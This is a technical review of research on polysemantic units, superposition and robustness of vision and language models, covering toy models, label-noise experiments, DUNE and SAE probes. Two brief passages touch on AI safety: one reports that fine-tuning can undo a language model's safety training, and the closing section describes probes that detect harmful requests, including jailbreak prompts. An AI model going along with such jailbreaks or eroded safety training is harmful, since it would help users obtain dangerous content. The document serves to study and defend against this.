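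Capacity may explain why CLIP models encode more concepts before fine-tuning than after. Training on captions should make more features important enough to get some capacity, and fine-tuning on ImageNet makes many of them unimportant. But nobody has measured the capacities of CLIP's features.

### Polysemantic units without scarcity

Lecomte and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in networks with enough neurons for every feature, so limited capacity may not be their only cause. According to Shi and colleagues, they arise because the starting weights are random, and one neuron may by chance begin as the best match for several features. Noise during training and training methods that favour sparse activations can then fix that arrangement in place.

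Features can share a neuron by chance even when most neurons are unused. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron, although at least 900 neurons would have no feature.

This kind of polysemanticity affects robustness differently. If two features depend on the same neuron and no other, they can interfere, as in superposition, but the layer doesn't gain superposition's advantage of holding more features than it could with a separate neuron for each.

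### One unit and two features

The smallest case of superposition is one unit that stores two features, each either 0 or 1:

*h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂

Elhage and colleagues found that these opposite pairs are common. A network with 400 features and 30 dimensions stored about two features per dimension across a wide range of sparsity levels.

Let *x*₁ stand for "cat" and *x*₂ for "car". A reading of +1 then means a cat and −1 means a car. A picture with neither gives 0, but so does a picture with both, and no later layer can distinguish the two cases from this unit alone.

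Suppose cats and cars are equally common, and a fraction *q* of the pictures with one also contain the other. The shared unit recovers a feature whenever it appears without the other, so it recovers a share 1 − *q* of all active features. A unit reserved for cats (*h* = *x*₁) recovers every cat and no cars, which is half of all active features, so the shared unit recovers more when *q* is below 0.5.

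The table gives three made-up sets of pictures. The shared unit and the reserved unit stay the same throughout.

| Pictures | Cats | Cars | Pictures with both | Shared unit recovers | Reserved unit recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100 | 100 | 10 | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Car park without cats | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Street where cats sleep on cars | 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

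On the training set, the shared unit is clearly better. In the car park, its advantage grows because the reserved unit has no information about cars. On the street, where cats and cars usually appear together, the reserved unit is better. An engineer could not have known from the training results which of the two shifts to expect.

The same reasoning applies when one feature is more common than the other. The shared unit recovers more features than a unit reserved for the more common one if the rarer feature appears alone more often than it appears with the other. A shift that makes one feature rare can therefore give the reserved unit the advantage, if the rare feature's few remaining appearances are mostly alongside the other feature.

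Which unit is better also depends on the task. If the labels depend only on whether there is a cat, the reserved unit always gives the right answer, while the shared unit misses every cat that appears with a car. The two do equally well only if cats and cars never appear together. If the labels depend only on cars, the unit reserved for cats is useless, so the shared unit is better unless cars always come with cats.

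A model can also store a feature without using it. In the car park, the shared unit helps only if the classifier has learned what a negative reading means. A zero-shot classifier might have learned this from captions about cars. A classifier trained only to label cats might ignore negative readings, in which case the extra feature would make no difference.

### How training data decide which features share

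A network won't pair features at random if some pairs cause fewer errors than others. Elhage and colleagues tested this by making some features in the toy model always occur together and others never. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where they interfere with each other least. Features that always occurred together tended to lie at right angles. When the model had too few dimensions for that, they pointed in similar directions, and in some cases the network merged them into a single feature.

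In a larger example, *Toy Models of Superposition* used two sets of ten features and a layer with ten dimensions. The features in each set always occurred together. After training, the ten directions within each set were nearly at right angles, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. One set could represent parts of animals (fur, ears and eyes) and the other parts of buildings (corners, windows and doors). This arrangement causes little interference if the training pictures rarely combine the two.

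The arrangement is therefore fitted to the training data, and a shift can undo its benefit. A picture of a cat on a windowsill would activate both sets at once, causing the cat and window features to interfere. A network trained on more varied combinations, including pictures like this one, might have arranged its features differently. So the toy model gives one reason why varied training data could make a network robust even if its units remain just as polysemantic.

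In the two-feature example, recovery depends on how often the features occur together, not on their correlation. Suppose cats and cars each appear in 5% of pictures, and 30% of the pictures with a cat also contain a car. The two are positively correlated, yet the shared unit still recovers 70% of each. If cats and cars each appeared in 60% of pictures, independently, their correlation would be zero, but the shared unit would recover only 40% of each.

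*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues for a similar distinction in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It derives mathematically that SAE units become polysemantic when features often occur together, whether or not they are positively correlated. The effect is the opposite in the toy network, where features that rarely occur together are the best candidates for sharing a dimension. An SAE may therefore separate features that share a dimension in the network but mix others that often appear in the same image.

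Some overlap between features may also be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions to save space from features that share them because they are related. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" might share a dimension because they rarely appear in the same text, while the days of the week might lie in a common plane because their order matters. In an image encoder, overlapping directions for "cat" and "lynx" could make an unfamiliar photograph of a lynx look partly like a cat, and mistaking a lynx for a cat is a smaller error than mistaking it for a piano. Separating those directions would remove interference, but also information about how similar the animals are.

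### Arguments for mixing

One argument for polysemantic units comes from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat each layer as a channel whose neurons can fail through dropout, a common training method that switches off a random fraction *D* of neurons. If the layers have no redundancy, the information in those neurons is lost, and about (1 − *D*)ᴺ of the original capacity is left after *N* layers. With an error-correcting code, about 1 − *D* is left, however many layers there are. For *D* = 20% and five layers, about 33% is left without redundancy and 80% with it.

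Error-correcting codes are linked to polysemanticity because they spread each piece of information over several neurons. For example, three neurons could encode two features by outputting *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the third is polysemantic. If any one neuron fails, and the next layer can tell which, that layer can work out both features from the other two neurons. Monosemantic neurons could also make the layer reliable if each feature had two copies, but that would take four neurons instead of three.

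Marshall and Kirchner also used different amounts of dropout to train autoencoders, networks that rebuild their input, on images. More dropout generally led to more redundant activations, which supports the claim that networks learn redundancy when neurons are unreliable.

The same argument counts against superposition in a layer of fixed size, because redundancy uses capacity that could store other features. In Marshall and Kirchner's comparison, a polysemantic code with redundancy keeps its information under dropout, but a monosemantic code loses information, and so does a superposition code that packs in as many features as possible. A layer therefore can't get the full benefit of both extra features and redundancy.

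Natural distribution shifts also affect related neurons together instead of switching off neurons at random. When a photograph becomes a sketch, all the neurons that depend on texture change together, so one can't serve as a backup for another. Redundancy doesn't distinguish the robust CLIP models from non-robust models either, since two of the non-robust caption models repeat their concepts in more directions than most of the robust ResNets do.

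Neuroscientists have a separate argument, about mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to Rigotti and colleagues, who used it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of variables. In 2013 they analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. The activity of a group of neurons had more dimensions when individual neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of the task's conditions than when each responded to a single condition or a linear mixture. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of ways a linear classifier can divide up the conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

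Suppose a later layer has to detect pictures with a cat or a car but not both. It can't do this by comparing a weighted sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ with a threshold. If a third neuron outputs *x*₁*x*₂, and so responds only to cats and cars together, the layer can compute the answer as *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂. A neuron that outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂ wouldn't help, because that is a linear mixture, which a weighted sum can already compute. *Neural population coding* makes the same distinction and explains that linear mixtures leave the activity in fewer dimensions, so reading out the information can require complex nonlinear operations.

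*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) argues that nonlinear mixing makes a signal more reliable when neurons are noisy, whatever the task. This benefit doesn't depend on a linear readout. For example, suppose one representation of an object's colour and shape has a neuron for "red" and a neuron for "round", both active at strength 1. Another has a single neuron for "red and round", active at strength 1.41, so the sum of squared activations is the same. Changing only the colour moves the first representation by a distance of 1.41 and the second by 2, so noise is less likely to turn one object into another in the mixed representation.

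Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 100 neurons if each combination has its own neuron, but only 20 if each colour and each shape has its own. Superposition, by contrast, reduces the number of neurons needed.

Neurons that respond to particular combinations of features could also make a network worse at handling new combinations. If the training pictures never showed a purple banana, no neuron has learned to respond to "purple and banana", whereas separate neurons for colour and shape would recognise both parts. Many natural shifts consist of new combinations of familiar things, such as a kitchen knife on a bed in ObjectNet. The argument from mixed selectivity is good evidence that mixing can protect against noisy neurons, but not that it protects against these shifts.

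Concept probing isn't a good test of the idea either, because it can't identify nonlinear mixtures. A neuron that responds only to cats together with cars would probably fail the tests for both "cat" and "car", since most pictures of one don't include the other and wouldn't activate it. A layer full of such neurons could have strong mixed selectivity even though probing finds few concepts per unit.

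### A theorem against mixing

Zhang and colleagues argue that monosemantic units are more robust, and support this with two theorems about a single unit. There are two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The task is to say whether *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂. The monosemantic unit outputs *x*₁ and the polysemantic unit outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂. To measure how well a unit separates the two labels, they use

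*J* = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the unit's average outputs for the two labels, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations around them. A high *J* is meant to show that the labels are easy to tell apart.

Theorem 4.1 states that the polysemantic unit has the higher *J* when all labels are correct. Theorem 4.2 states that when a fraction η of the training labels are wrong, the polysemantic unit loses a larger share of its *J*, and that the monosemantic unit has the higher *J* once η reaches 25%.

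The crossover depends on the scale of the unit's output. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies the distance between the averages by 10 and the product of the standard deviations by 100, so *J* falls to a tenth of its previous value. But the labels remain exactly as easy to separate, because a classifier can divide its weight by 10.

The two units in the theorem have different scales. The direction *x*₁ has length 1, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ has length √2. Dividing the polysemantic output by √2 gives both directions the same length. In the table, the *J* values for correct labels in the first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other values follow from the same set-up.

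| Wrong labels | *x*₁ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 14.37 |
| 25% | 2.10 | 2.09 | 2.96 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.02 |

After rescaling, the polysemantic unit has the higher *J* at every noise rate below 50%, so the crossover disappears. Even at the original scale, the monosemantic unit's lead after the crossover never exceeds about 9%.

The polysemantic unit's proportional loss is still larger after rescaling because the unit separated the classes better to begin with. Wrong labels put some examples from each class into the other, and the further apart the two classes are, the more these misplaced examples add to the standard deviations.

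Accuracy gives a clearer comparison than *J*. The correct label depends only on whether *x*₁ − *x*₂ is above zero, so the polysemantic unit with a cut-off at zero is always right. The best cut-off on *x*₁ alone is 0.375, which gives 77% accuracy. If fewer than half the labels are wrong, neither best cut-off changes, because the majority label at each value of the unit stays the same. A classifier trained on a few noisy examples might still miss the best cut-off. Zhang and colleagues suggest that polysemantic features make such overfitting more likely, but *J* doesn't measure it.

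Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for input noise, with a crossover at a noise level of about 0.55. This noise enters the polysemantic unit through both features, which does resemble interference. Dividing by √2 removes this crossover too.

The polysemantic unit does well in this example because the task is exactly the comparison that *x*₁ − *x*₂ computes. If the task were to say whether *x*₁ is above 0.5, the monosemantic unit would be perfect and the polysemantic one would not. As with the cats and cars, the result depends on the task, so the example isn't a fair argument for polysemanticity either.

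Another problem is that the features are dense. A zero probability of 0.2 means that each feature is active on 80% of inputs, and both are active on 64%. In the earlier example with binary features, this would correspond to *q* = 0.8, far above the point where sharing stops being worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues found superposition when features were sparse, so a trained network would be unlikely to learn the polysemantic unit on the data for which the theorems compare the two units.

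### The simulation with forty features

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 40 features, 20 dimensions and the same zero probability, in which the label was whichever feature was largest. They compared a layer that stored 20 features separately with one that stored more features in superposition, and trained a linear classifier on each. The layer with superposition was more accurate on clean data, but less accurate when 90% of the training labels were wrong or when random noise was added to the test inputs.

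This is better evidence than the theorems because it measures accuracy and doesn't depend on the scale of a unit. The layer without superposition has no information about half the features, so it can identify the largest feature only about half the time. It was still more accurate than the superposed layer under heavy noise, so the superposed layer must have lost much of its accuracy.

But on average 32 of the 40 features are active on each input, so interference is nearly as severe as it can be. We don't know whether the result would hold for sparse features, where superposition causes fewer errors. Rerunning the simulation with each feature's probability of being zero raised to 0.9 or more could test this.

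Neither kind of noise is much like a natural distribution shift. Wrong labels affect what the classifier learns but leave the test images unchanged. Random input noise disturbs every feature independently. When the images change from photographs to sketches, the labels remain correct, and some features disappear at the same time as others become common. Zhang and colleagues tested sketches in their image experiments, but their toy model doesn't include a comparable shift.

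One could model a natural distribution shift with the networks of Elhage and colleagues by changing which features occur together between training and testing, while keeping all labels correct. Suppose that animals and buildings never share a picture during training. If the test pictures combine them, a layer that stores features in superposition should lose more accuracy than a layer that stores fewer features separately. If the test pictures instead show buildings more often, but still without animals, the superposed layer should lose less accuracy, provided the separate layer had dropped some of the building features.

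## Does making units encode fewer concepts change robustness?

Making units encode fewer concepts can raise or lower robustness, depending on how researchers change the units. Networks whose neurons each responded to fewer classes were less accurate on noisy and blurred images in one set of experiments, but more accurate on noisy images in another. A third method splits polysemantic units into more monosemantic ones without changing the network's answers, so it doesn't affect robustness. Very little of this evidence concerns natural distribution shifts.

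### Removing selective units

Researchers had long drawn attention to neurons that respond to a single class, but hadn't tested whether networks depend on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this by ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They fixed a neuron's activation at zero for every image and measured how much worse the network performed. In convolutional networks, they ablated a whole channel, which is one neuron's activations at every position in the image.

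Class selectivity, which is 1 for a unit that only one class activates, was a poor predictor of a unit's importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.43, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

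Morcos and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each channel's activations during training. Networks trained with it had less selective channels and kept more of their accuracy when channels were removed. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. But batch normalisation changes a lot besides selectivity, so the comparison can't show that lower selectivity was responsible.

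Their other main result concerns how much a network relies on individual units. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with various training settings and measured how well each one kept its accuracy as they removed more and more channels. Networks that kept more of their accuracy tended to have higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.91. Like Crabbé and colleagues, they hoped to judge networks by their internals, without test data. However, a network can rely little on any one unit either because its units are polysemantic or because it has several copies of each monosemantic unit, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. The training and test images also came from the same distribution, so the result is about ordinary generalisation, not robustness to shifts.

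### Lowering class selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed selectivity on purpose. They added a term to the loss that the network minimises during training:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

The average is taken over the units in each convolutional layer, then over the layers. A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it. At α = −2, for example, lowering average selectivity by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.2, so training favours less selective units unless they raise the classification loss by more than 0.2.

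They trained ResNet18 networks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20 training runs for each value of α. They tested the networks on versions of the test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Without the extra term, the networks labelled 13.5% of the corrupted images correctly. At α = −2 they labelled 17% correctly, the best result for any α. Raising selectivity made little difference up to α = 1 and lowered accuracy beyond that.

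Lower selectivity improved robustness to all 15 types of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in the larger ResNet50, and 14 of 19 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. Lower selectivity can also improve accuracy on clean images, which might have explained these gains, but Leavitt and Morcos found similar results after controlling for clean accuracy.

The effect reversed for adversarial attacks, which use the network's own gradients to find small pixel changes that raise its error as much as possible. Networks with low selectivity were more vulnerable to these attacks than networks with high selectivity. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had reported the same pair of opposite effects a few months earlier.

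They suggest an explanation based on how sensitive each unit is to small changes in the image. This sensitivity varies a lot between images and between units in highly selective networks, but is more even in less selective ones, so an attacker can exploit more units on any given image. Random corruptions don't target units in this way, and spreading the information about each class over many units may reduce the damage these corruptions do.

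Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. Training networks with AugMix, a method that improves robustness by mixing altered copies of each training image, lowered average selectivity by about as much as an α between −0.1 and −0.2. So robust training can reduce selectivity, and a correlation between the two in finished networks wouldn't show which caused the other. But the reduction was small, since accuracy on corrupted images peaked at an α at least ten times as strong.

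These experiments are only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because a unit with low class selectivity may respond to a single concept that many classes share. If the extra loss term mainly encouraged such units, the less selective networks could have been more robust without being more polysemantic. Probing the networks for labelled concepts at each value of α would show whether their units respond to one concept or several.

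The corruptions are not natural distribution shifts either, because a program applied them to existing photographs.

### Training networks with non-negative features

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the opposite in experiments on real images, using a ResNet-18 and two methods of making units more monosemantic. They intended their theorems and simulation with artificial features to explain these results.

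The baseline was SimCLR, which learns by comparing altered copies of images. Fang and colleagues used the same method for NoCLIP. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) differs from SimCLR only in that it passes the embeddings through a function such as ReLU to remove negative values.

This small change affects how the encoder can separate unrelated images. Contrastive training measures the similarity of two embeddings by multiplying their values unit by unit and adding the products. In SimCLR, a cat image with the embedding (1, 1) and a car image with the embedding (1, −1) have a similarity of 1 − 1 = 0, although both activate the first unit. With non-negative values, no product can cancel another, so the similarity is zero only if no unit is active for both images, as in (1, 0) and (0, 1). According to Zhang and colleagues, most NCL units respond almost entirely to images from one class.

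Their other method was to train an SAE on the outputs of the trained SimCLR network. The SAE had 2,048 units, no more than its input had dimensions, which is unusual for an SAE. For each image, it kept only the 256 most active units.

For each method, Zhang and colleagues froze the network, replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on the network's features. The test labels stayed correct. The table gives the percentage of test images each classifier labelled correctly. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100 contains tiny images in 100 classes.

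| Wrong training labels | ImageNet-100: SimCLR | NCL | SAE | CIFAR-100: SimCLR | NCL | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| 10% | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| 80% | 48.9 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 39.1 |

With correct labels, the more monosemantic features perform slightly worse or about the same. With 90% wrong labels on ImageNet-100, NCL is 13.7 points better than SimCLR and the SAE is 11.5 points better. Zhang and colleagues tested nine rates of label noise across both datasets, and NCL and the SAE beat SimCLR at every one.

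Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, NCL's accuracy rises from 52.8% to 53.9% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about a point probably reflect variation between training runs. The gains at high noise rates are much too large to be explained by that variation.

### How much of this evidence concerns natural shifts?

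Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean ImageNet-100 and changed the test images. NCL and the SAE both labelled more images correctly than SimCLR when the researchers added random noise to the pixels, and their lead grew with the amount of noise.

They also report gains for both methods on what they call real-world shifts, which they tested using the matching 100 classes from ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. But only ImageNet-Sketch is a natural distribution shift. Stylized-ImageNet consists of photographs that a program repainted in the styles of various artworks, which removes much of the original texture but keeps the shapes.

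The evidence about natural shifts comes from one test set of sketches. But all three methods are almost equally accurate on clean ImageNet-100, so higher accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain why one does better on sketches. Such a gain would therefore also count as effective robustness.

Still, a gain on sketches may not carry over to other shifts, as Nguyen and colleagues found with CLIP's training sources. Testing the same three classifiers on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet would show whether the benefit is general or specific to sketches.

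The experiment is also limited by its scale. A ResNet-18 trained on 100 classes is far smaller than most CLIP models and learned from a much narrower range of images. It may have had little of the robustness to natural shifts that CLIP models have. If so, the experiment can't show how more monosemantic units would affect that robustness.

### Monosemantic units or less overfitting?

Even the large gains under label noise may not come from monosemantic units. With 100 classes and 90% label noise, the correct label is still the most common one among the photographs of each class. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for most classes, so about 130 photographs of boathouses would keep the label "boathouse" and only about 12 would get each of the other 99 labels. A classifier can still do well if it learns the overall pattern, but it will mostly learn mistakes if it memorises individual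 labels. Any change that discourages memorising should therefore help, whether or not it makes units monosemantic.

The fine-tuning experiments fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned SimCLR encoders on labelled ImageNet-100 images, with or without a ReLU before the classifier. With only 10% of the training images, the version with the ReLU was 3.9 points more accurate on the validation images but less accurate on the training images, which is typical of methods that reduce overfitting. With wrong labels, the gain in validation accuracy was as large as 11.9 points. Zhang and colleagues also describe monosemantic fine-tuning as a form of regularisation, which limits overfitting.

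Rotation gives another reason to doubt that the classifiers on frozen features benefit from monosemantic *units*. Suppose one rotates the NCL features of every image in the same random way, which makes the units polysemantic, and then trains a linear classifier by ordinary gradient descent, starting with all its weights at zero. Each update to the weights for a class is the classifier's error for that class multiplied by the image's features. Rotating the features therefore rotates every update, and the finished classifier gives every image exactly the same scores as before. Its accuracy would be the same for any amount of label noise. (Training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight separately, such as Adam, could give a somewhat different result.)

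So the gain must come from something that the rotation leaves unchanged, and the angles between images' feature vectors are a likely candidate. When a classifier learns from a mislabeled image, its scores for a second image change in proportion to the similarity of the two images' features. If boathouses and jeans activate different units, their feature vectors are at right angles, and a wrong label on a boathouse has no direct effect on how the classifier scores jeans. The vectors stay at right angles after a rotation, even though every unit now responds to both.

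Zhang and colleagues propose something similar, attributing the gain to better separation of features. But this explanation implies that the separation protects the classifier and that monosemantic units are a by-product of it. The same separation could also help with shifted images if, for example, a sketch of a boathouse still shared few features with jeans.

A simple control would test whether sparsity alone is enough to produce the robustness to wrong labels. One could rotate the SimCLR features at random, keep the 256 largest values for each image and set the rest to zero. These features would be as sparse as the SAE's, but their directions would not have been trained to match anything in the images. If a classifier on them were as robust to wrong labels as one on the SAE's features, the SAE's more monosemantic directions would have contributed nothing.

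The SimCLR classifier may also have had fewer input features than the SAE classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe training classifiers on the frozen backbone, and a standard ResNet-18 outputs 512 values per image. The SAE takes 2,048, the output size of the extra layers they added for contrastive training.

In one test where 95% of the labels were wrong, Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one designed for noisy labels. The new loss helped, and combining it with monosemantic features helped more. The features evidently do something that the new loss doesn't, but two unrelated ways to reduce overfitting could also work better together than one alone.

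In the SimCLR classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, the most active unit for each test image was much more semantically consistent when the classifier labelled the image correctly. For example, the unit with the largest weight for "boathouse", the most accurate class, responded mostly to boathouses, while the one for "jeans", the least accurate, responded to a mixture of classes.

This result is less informative than it seems, because semantic consistency uses the same class labels that the classifier has to predict. A unit that activates only for boathouses is bound to be useful for recognising them. Photographs of boathouses may also look more alike than photographs of jeans, which would make the unit more consistent and the class easier to recognise.

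A similar problem affects their experiment with the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared fine-tuning it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction, and with MonoLoRA, their version, which puts ReLUs inside the correction. Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, so they used a second model to score how harmful the answers were. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the average harm score rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with LoRA but fell to 3.53 with MonoLoRA. On a set of general instructions, the scores were almost the same (6.12 against 6.04).

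Zhang and colleagues reported how many values in the MonoLoRA correction were zero, but not how many concepts its units encoded. Because of the last ReLU, the correction can only add to a layer's outputs. MonoLoRA may therefore have preserved the safety training by limiting how fine-tuning can change the model.

### Splitting units without changing the network

One can also make units more monosemantic without changing the network's answers. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits each polysemantic unit of a trained network into several subunits that add up to the original.

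The method uses the fact that a unit's activation, before any function such as ReLU, is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars. It has a weight of 2 on a fur detector, 1.5 on a wheel detector and 0.4 on a neuron that measures brightness. DUNE proceeds in four steps:

1. It collects the images, or parts of images, that activate the unit most strongly.
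2. For each one, it multiplies the activations in the previous layer by the unit's weights, which shows where the activation came from. Cats activate the unit mostly through fur and cars mostly through wheels, so a clustering program sorts them into two groups.
3. It creates a subunit for each group and gives it the weights that matter most for that group. Weights that matter about equally for both are shared equally. The cat subunit gets weights of 2 on fur and 0.2 on brightness, and the car subunit gets 1.5 on wheels and 0.2 on brightness.
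4. It adds the subunits together and passes the sum on to the rest of the network.

If a picture contains both a cat and a car, and all three neurons in the previous layer have an activation of 1, the subunits output 2.2 and 1.7. Their sum, 3.9, is what the original unit would have output.

Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. In the table, coherence measures the similarity among the images that activate a unit most strongly. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all test images. The two SAEs are among the strongest alternatives the researchers tested.

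| Units | Coherence | Predictability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

The subunits are much more monosemantic than the original units by both measures, and accuracy is the same. The SAEs reduce accuracy by one to three points because they only approximate the layer's activations.

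Bağcı and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet images. However, the subunits add up to the original activation for every input, so the split network gives a sketch, or a photograph of an upside-down kettle, the same label as the original network does. Its accuracy and effective robustness on any shifted test set are therefore the same, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Hesse and co-workers split the channels of convolutional networks in 2025. According to Bağcı and colleagues, this method also preserves the network's outputs, but it needs labelled concepts and leaves one leftover unit that is hard to interpret. Because the outputs stay the same, the method can't change accuracy on shifted images either.

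Someone who believes that interference makes networks fragile could object that DUNE doesn't remove the interference. The next layer still receives only the sum, 3.9, which doesn't show how much came from the cat. The split would matter only if later layers could use the subunits separately.

One could test this by training a new classifier on the separate subunits and measuring its accuracy on shifted images. The layer that Bağcı and colleagues split has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so the subunits can carry information that the original outputs had lost. Training another classifier directly on the 3,072 inputs would show whether any gain in accuracy came from that extra information or from separating the concepts.

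Subunits could also help people repair a network. Bağcı and colleagues used them to remove a chosen object from the captions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They found the subunits that supported the answer "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and set them to zero. The most thorough version of this method removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects mentioned. Doing the same with the original units removed the object from 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects.

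An engineer might use the same technique on a network that relies on grass to recognise cows, by switching off its grass subunits. If the network then recognised cows away from grass more accurately, the improvement would come from removing a misleading cue. Splitting the units would only have made that cue easier to find.

### What these experiments show about cause

The finished models that Crabbé and colleagues compared often differed in more than their concept counts. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by training networks that had the same architecture and training images and differed systematically only in α. The extra loss term therefore caused the gain of 3.5 points on corrupted images. It is unclear whether the term worked by lowering selectivity or by changing something else, such as the number of dimensions in which the activations vary.

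The two sets of training experiments also disagree, so the number of concepts per unit can't by itself determine even the direction of the effect on robustness. Both groups used an 18-layer ResNet. One of Tiny ImageNet's 15 corruptions is Gaussian noise, which Zhang and colleagues also added to their test images. Leavitt and Morcos found that units tuned to *fewer* classes made networks worse at handling this noise, or at best no better, while Zhang and colleagues found that such units made networks better at it. DUNE shows that units can also become more monosemantic with no effect on robustness.

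The results may conflict because the researchers changed different layers. Leavitt and Morcos altered selectivity in all the convolutional layers, including early ones that detect edges and textures. Edges and textures are useful for recognising many classes, so forcing early units to specialise in one class could do harm. Zhang and colleagues changed the features at the end of the network, which are meant to separate the classes. Applying the selectivity term to only the early or only the late layers would test this explanation.

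For CLIP, the most direct test would be to fine-tune one model on ImageNet several times, with the same starting weights and training images but different values of α in the last layer. Researchers could then compare the resulting models on all five shifted test sets at equal ImageNet accuracy. If changing α altered the number of concepts per direction but not effective robustness, a change in polysemanticity would be unlikely to explain why CLIP models lose robustness in fine-tuning.

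## Do the separated features of large models hold up better under shift?

Classifiers built on SAE units have usually performed worse on unfamiliar data than classifiers built on a model's raw activations. If polysemantic units caused networks' fragility, one would expect the opposite, because SAE units tend to be more monosemantic than neurons. SAE units have been more useful for showing people which misleading cues a classifier relies on.

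Most of the direct tests use language models, for which researchers have published large collections of trained SAEs. As with linear probing in CLIP, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on one layer's activations. The probe predicts a label such as "this request is harmful". An SAE probe uses the activations of a few SAE units instead of the raw activations.

### Probes on 113 datasets

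Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and ran the texts through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B.

To build an SAE probe, they computed each SAE unit's average activation for the "yes" texts and for the "no" texts. They kept the 16 or 128 units with the largest difference and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with a logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, each with ten settings to choose from. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

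An engineer can't see the test data in advance, so Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on separate validation data. With plenty of ordinary training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes as options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't improve the average score when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They found much the same with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

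For eight of the tasks, they trained probes on the usual texts and tested them on 300 altered ones. They changed the language in three tasks, and in three others they altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The last two came from a collection of harder grammar and logic questions. Logistic regression on raw activations generalised better than the SAE probe overall. Most of these shifts are artificial, so they are only an approximate guide to natural ones.

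### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the same model, to recognise harmful requests. The 4,046 training examples came from one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, some of them disguised. The 3,850 shifted examples came from other sources and used other disguises, including new jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into complying). Some harmless examples also looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

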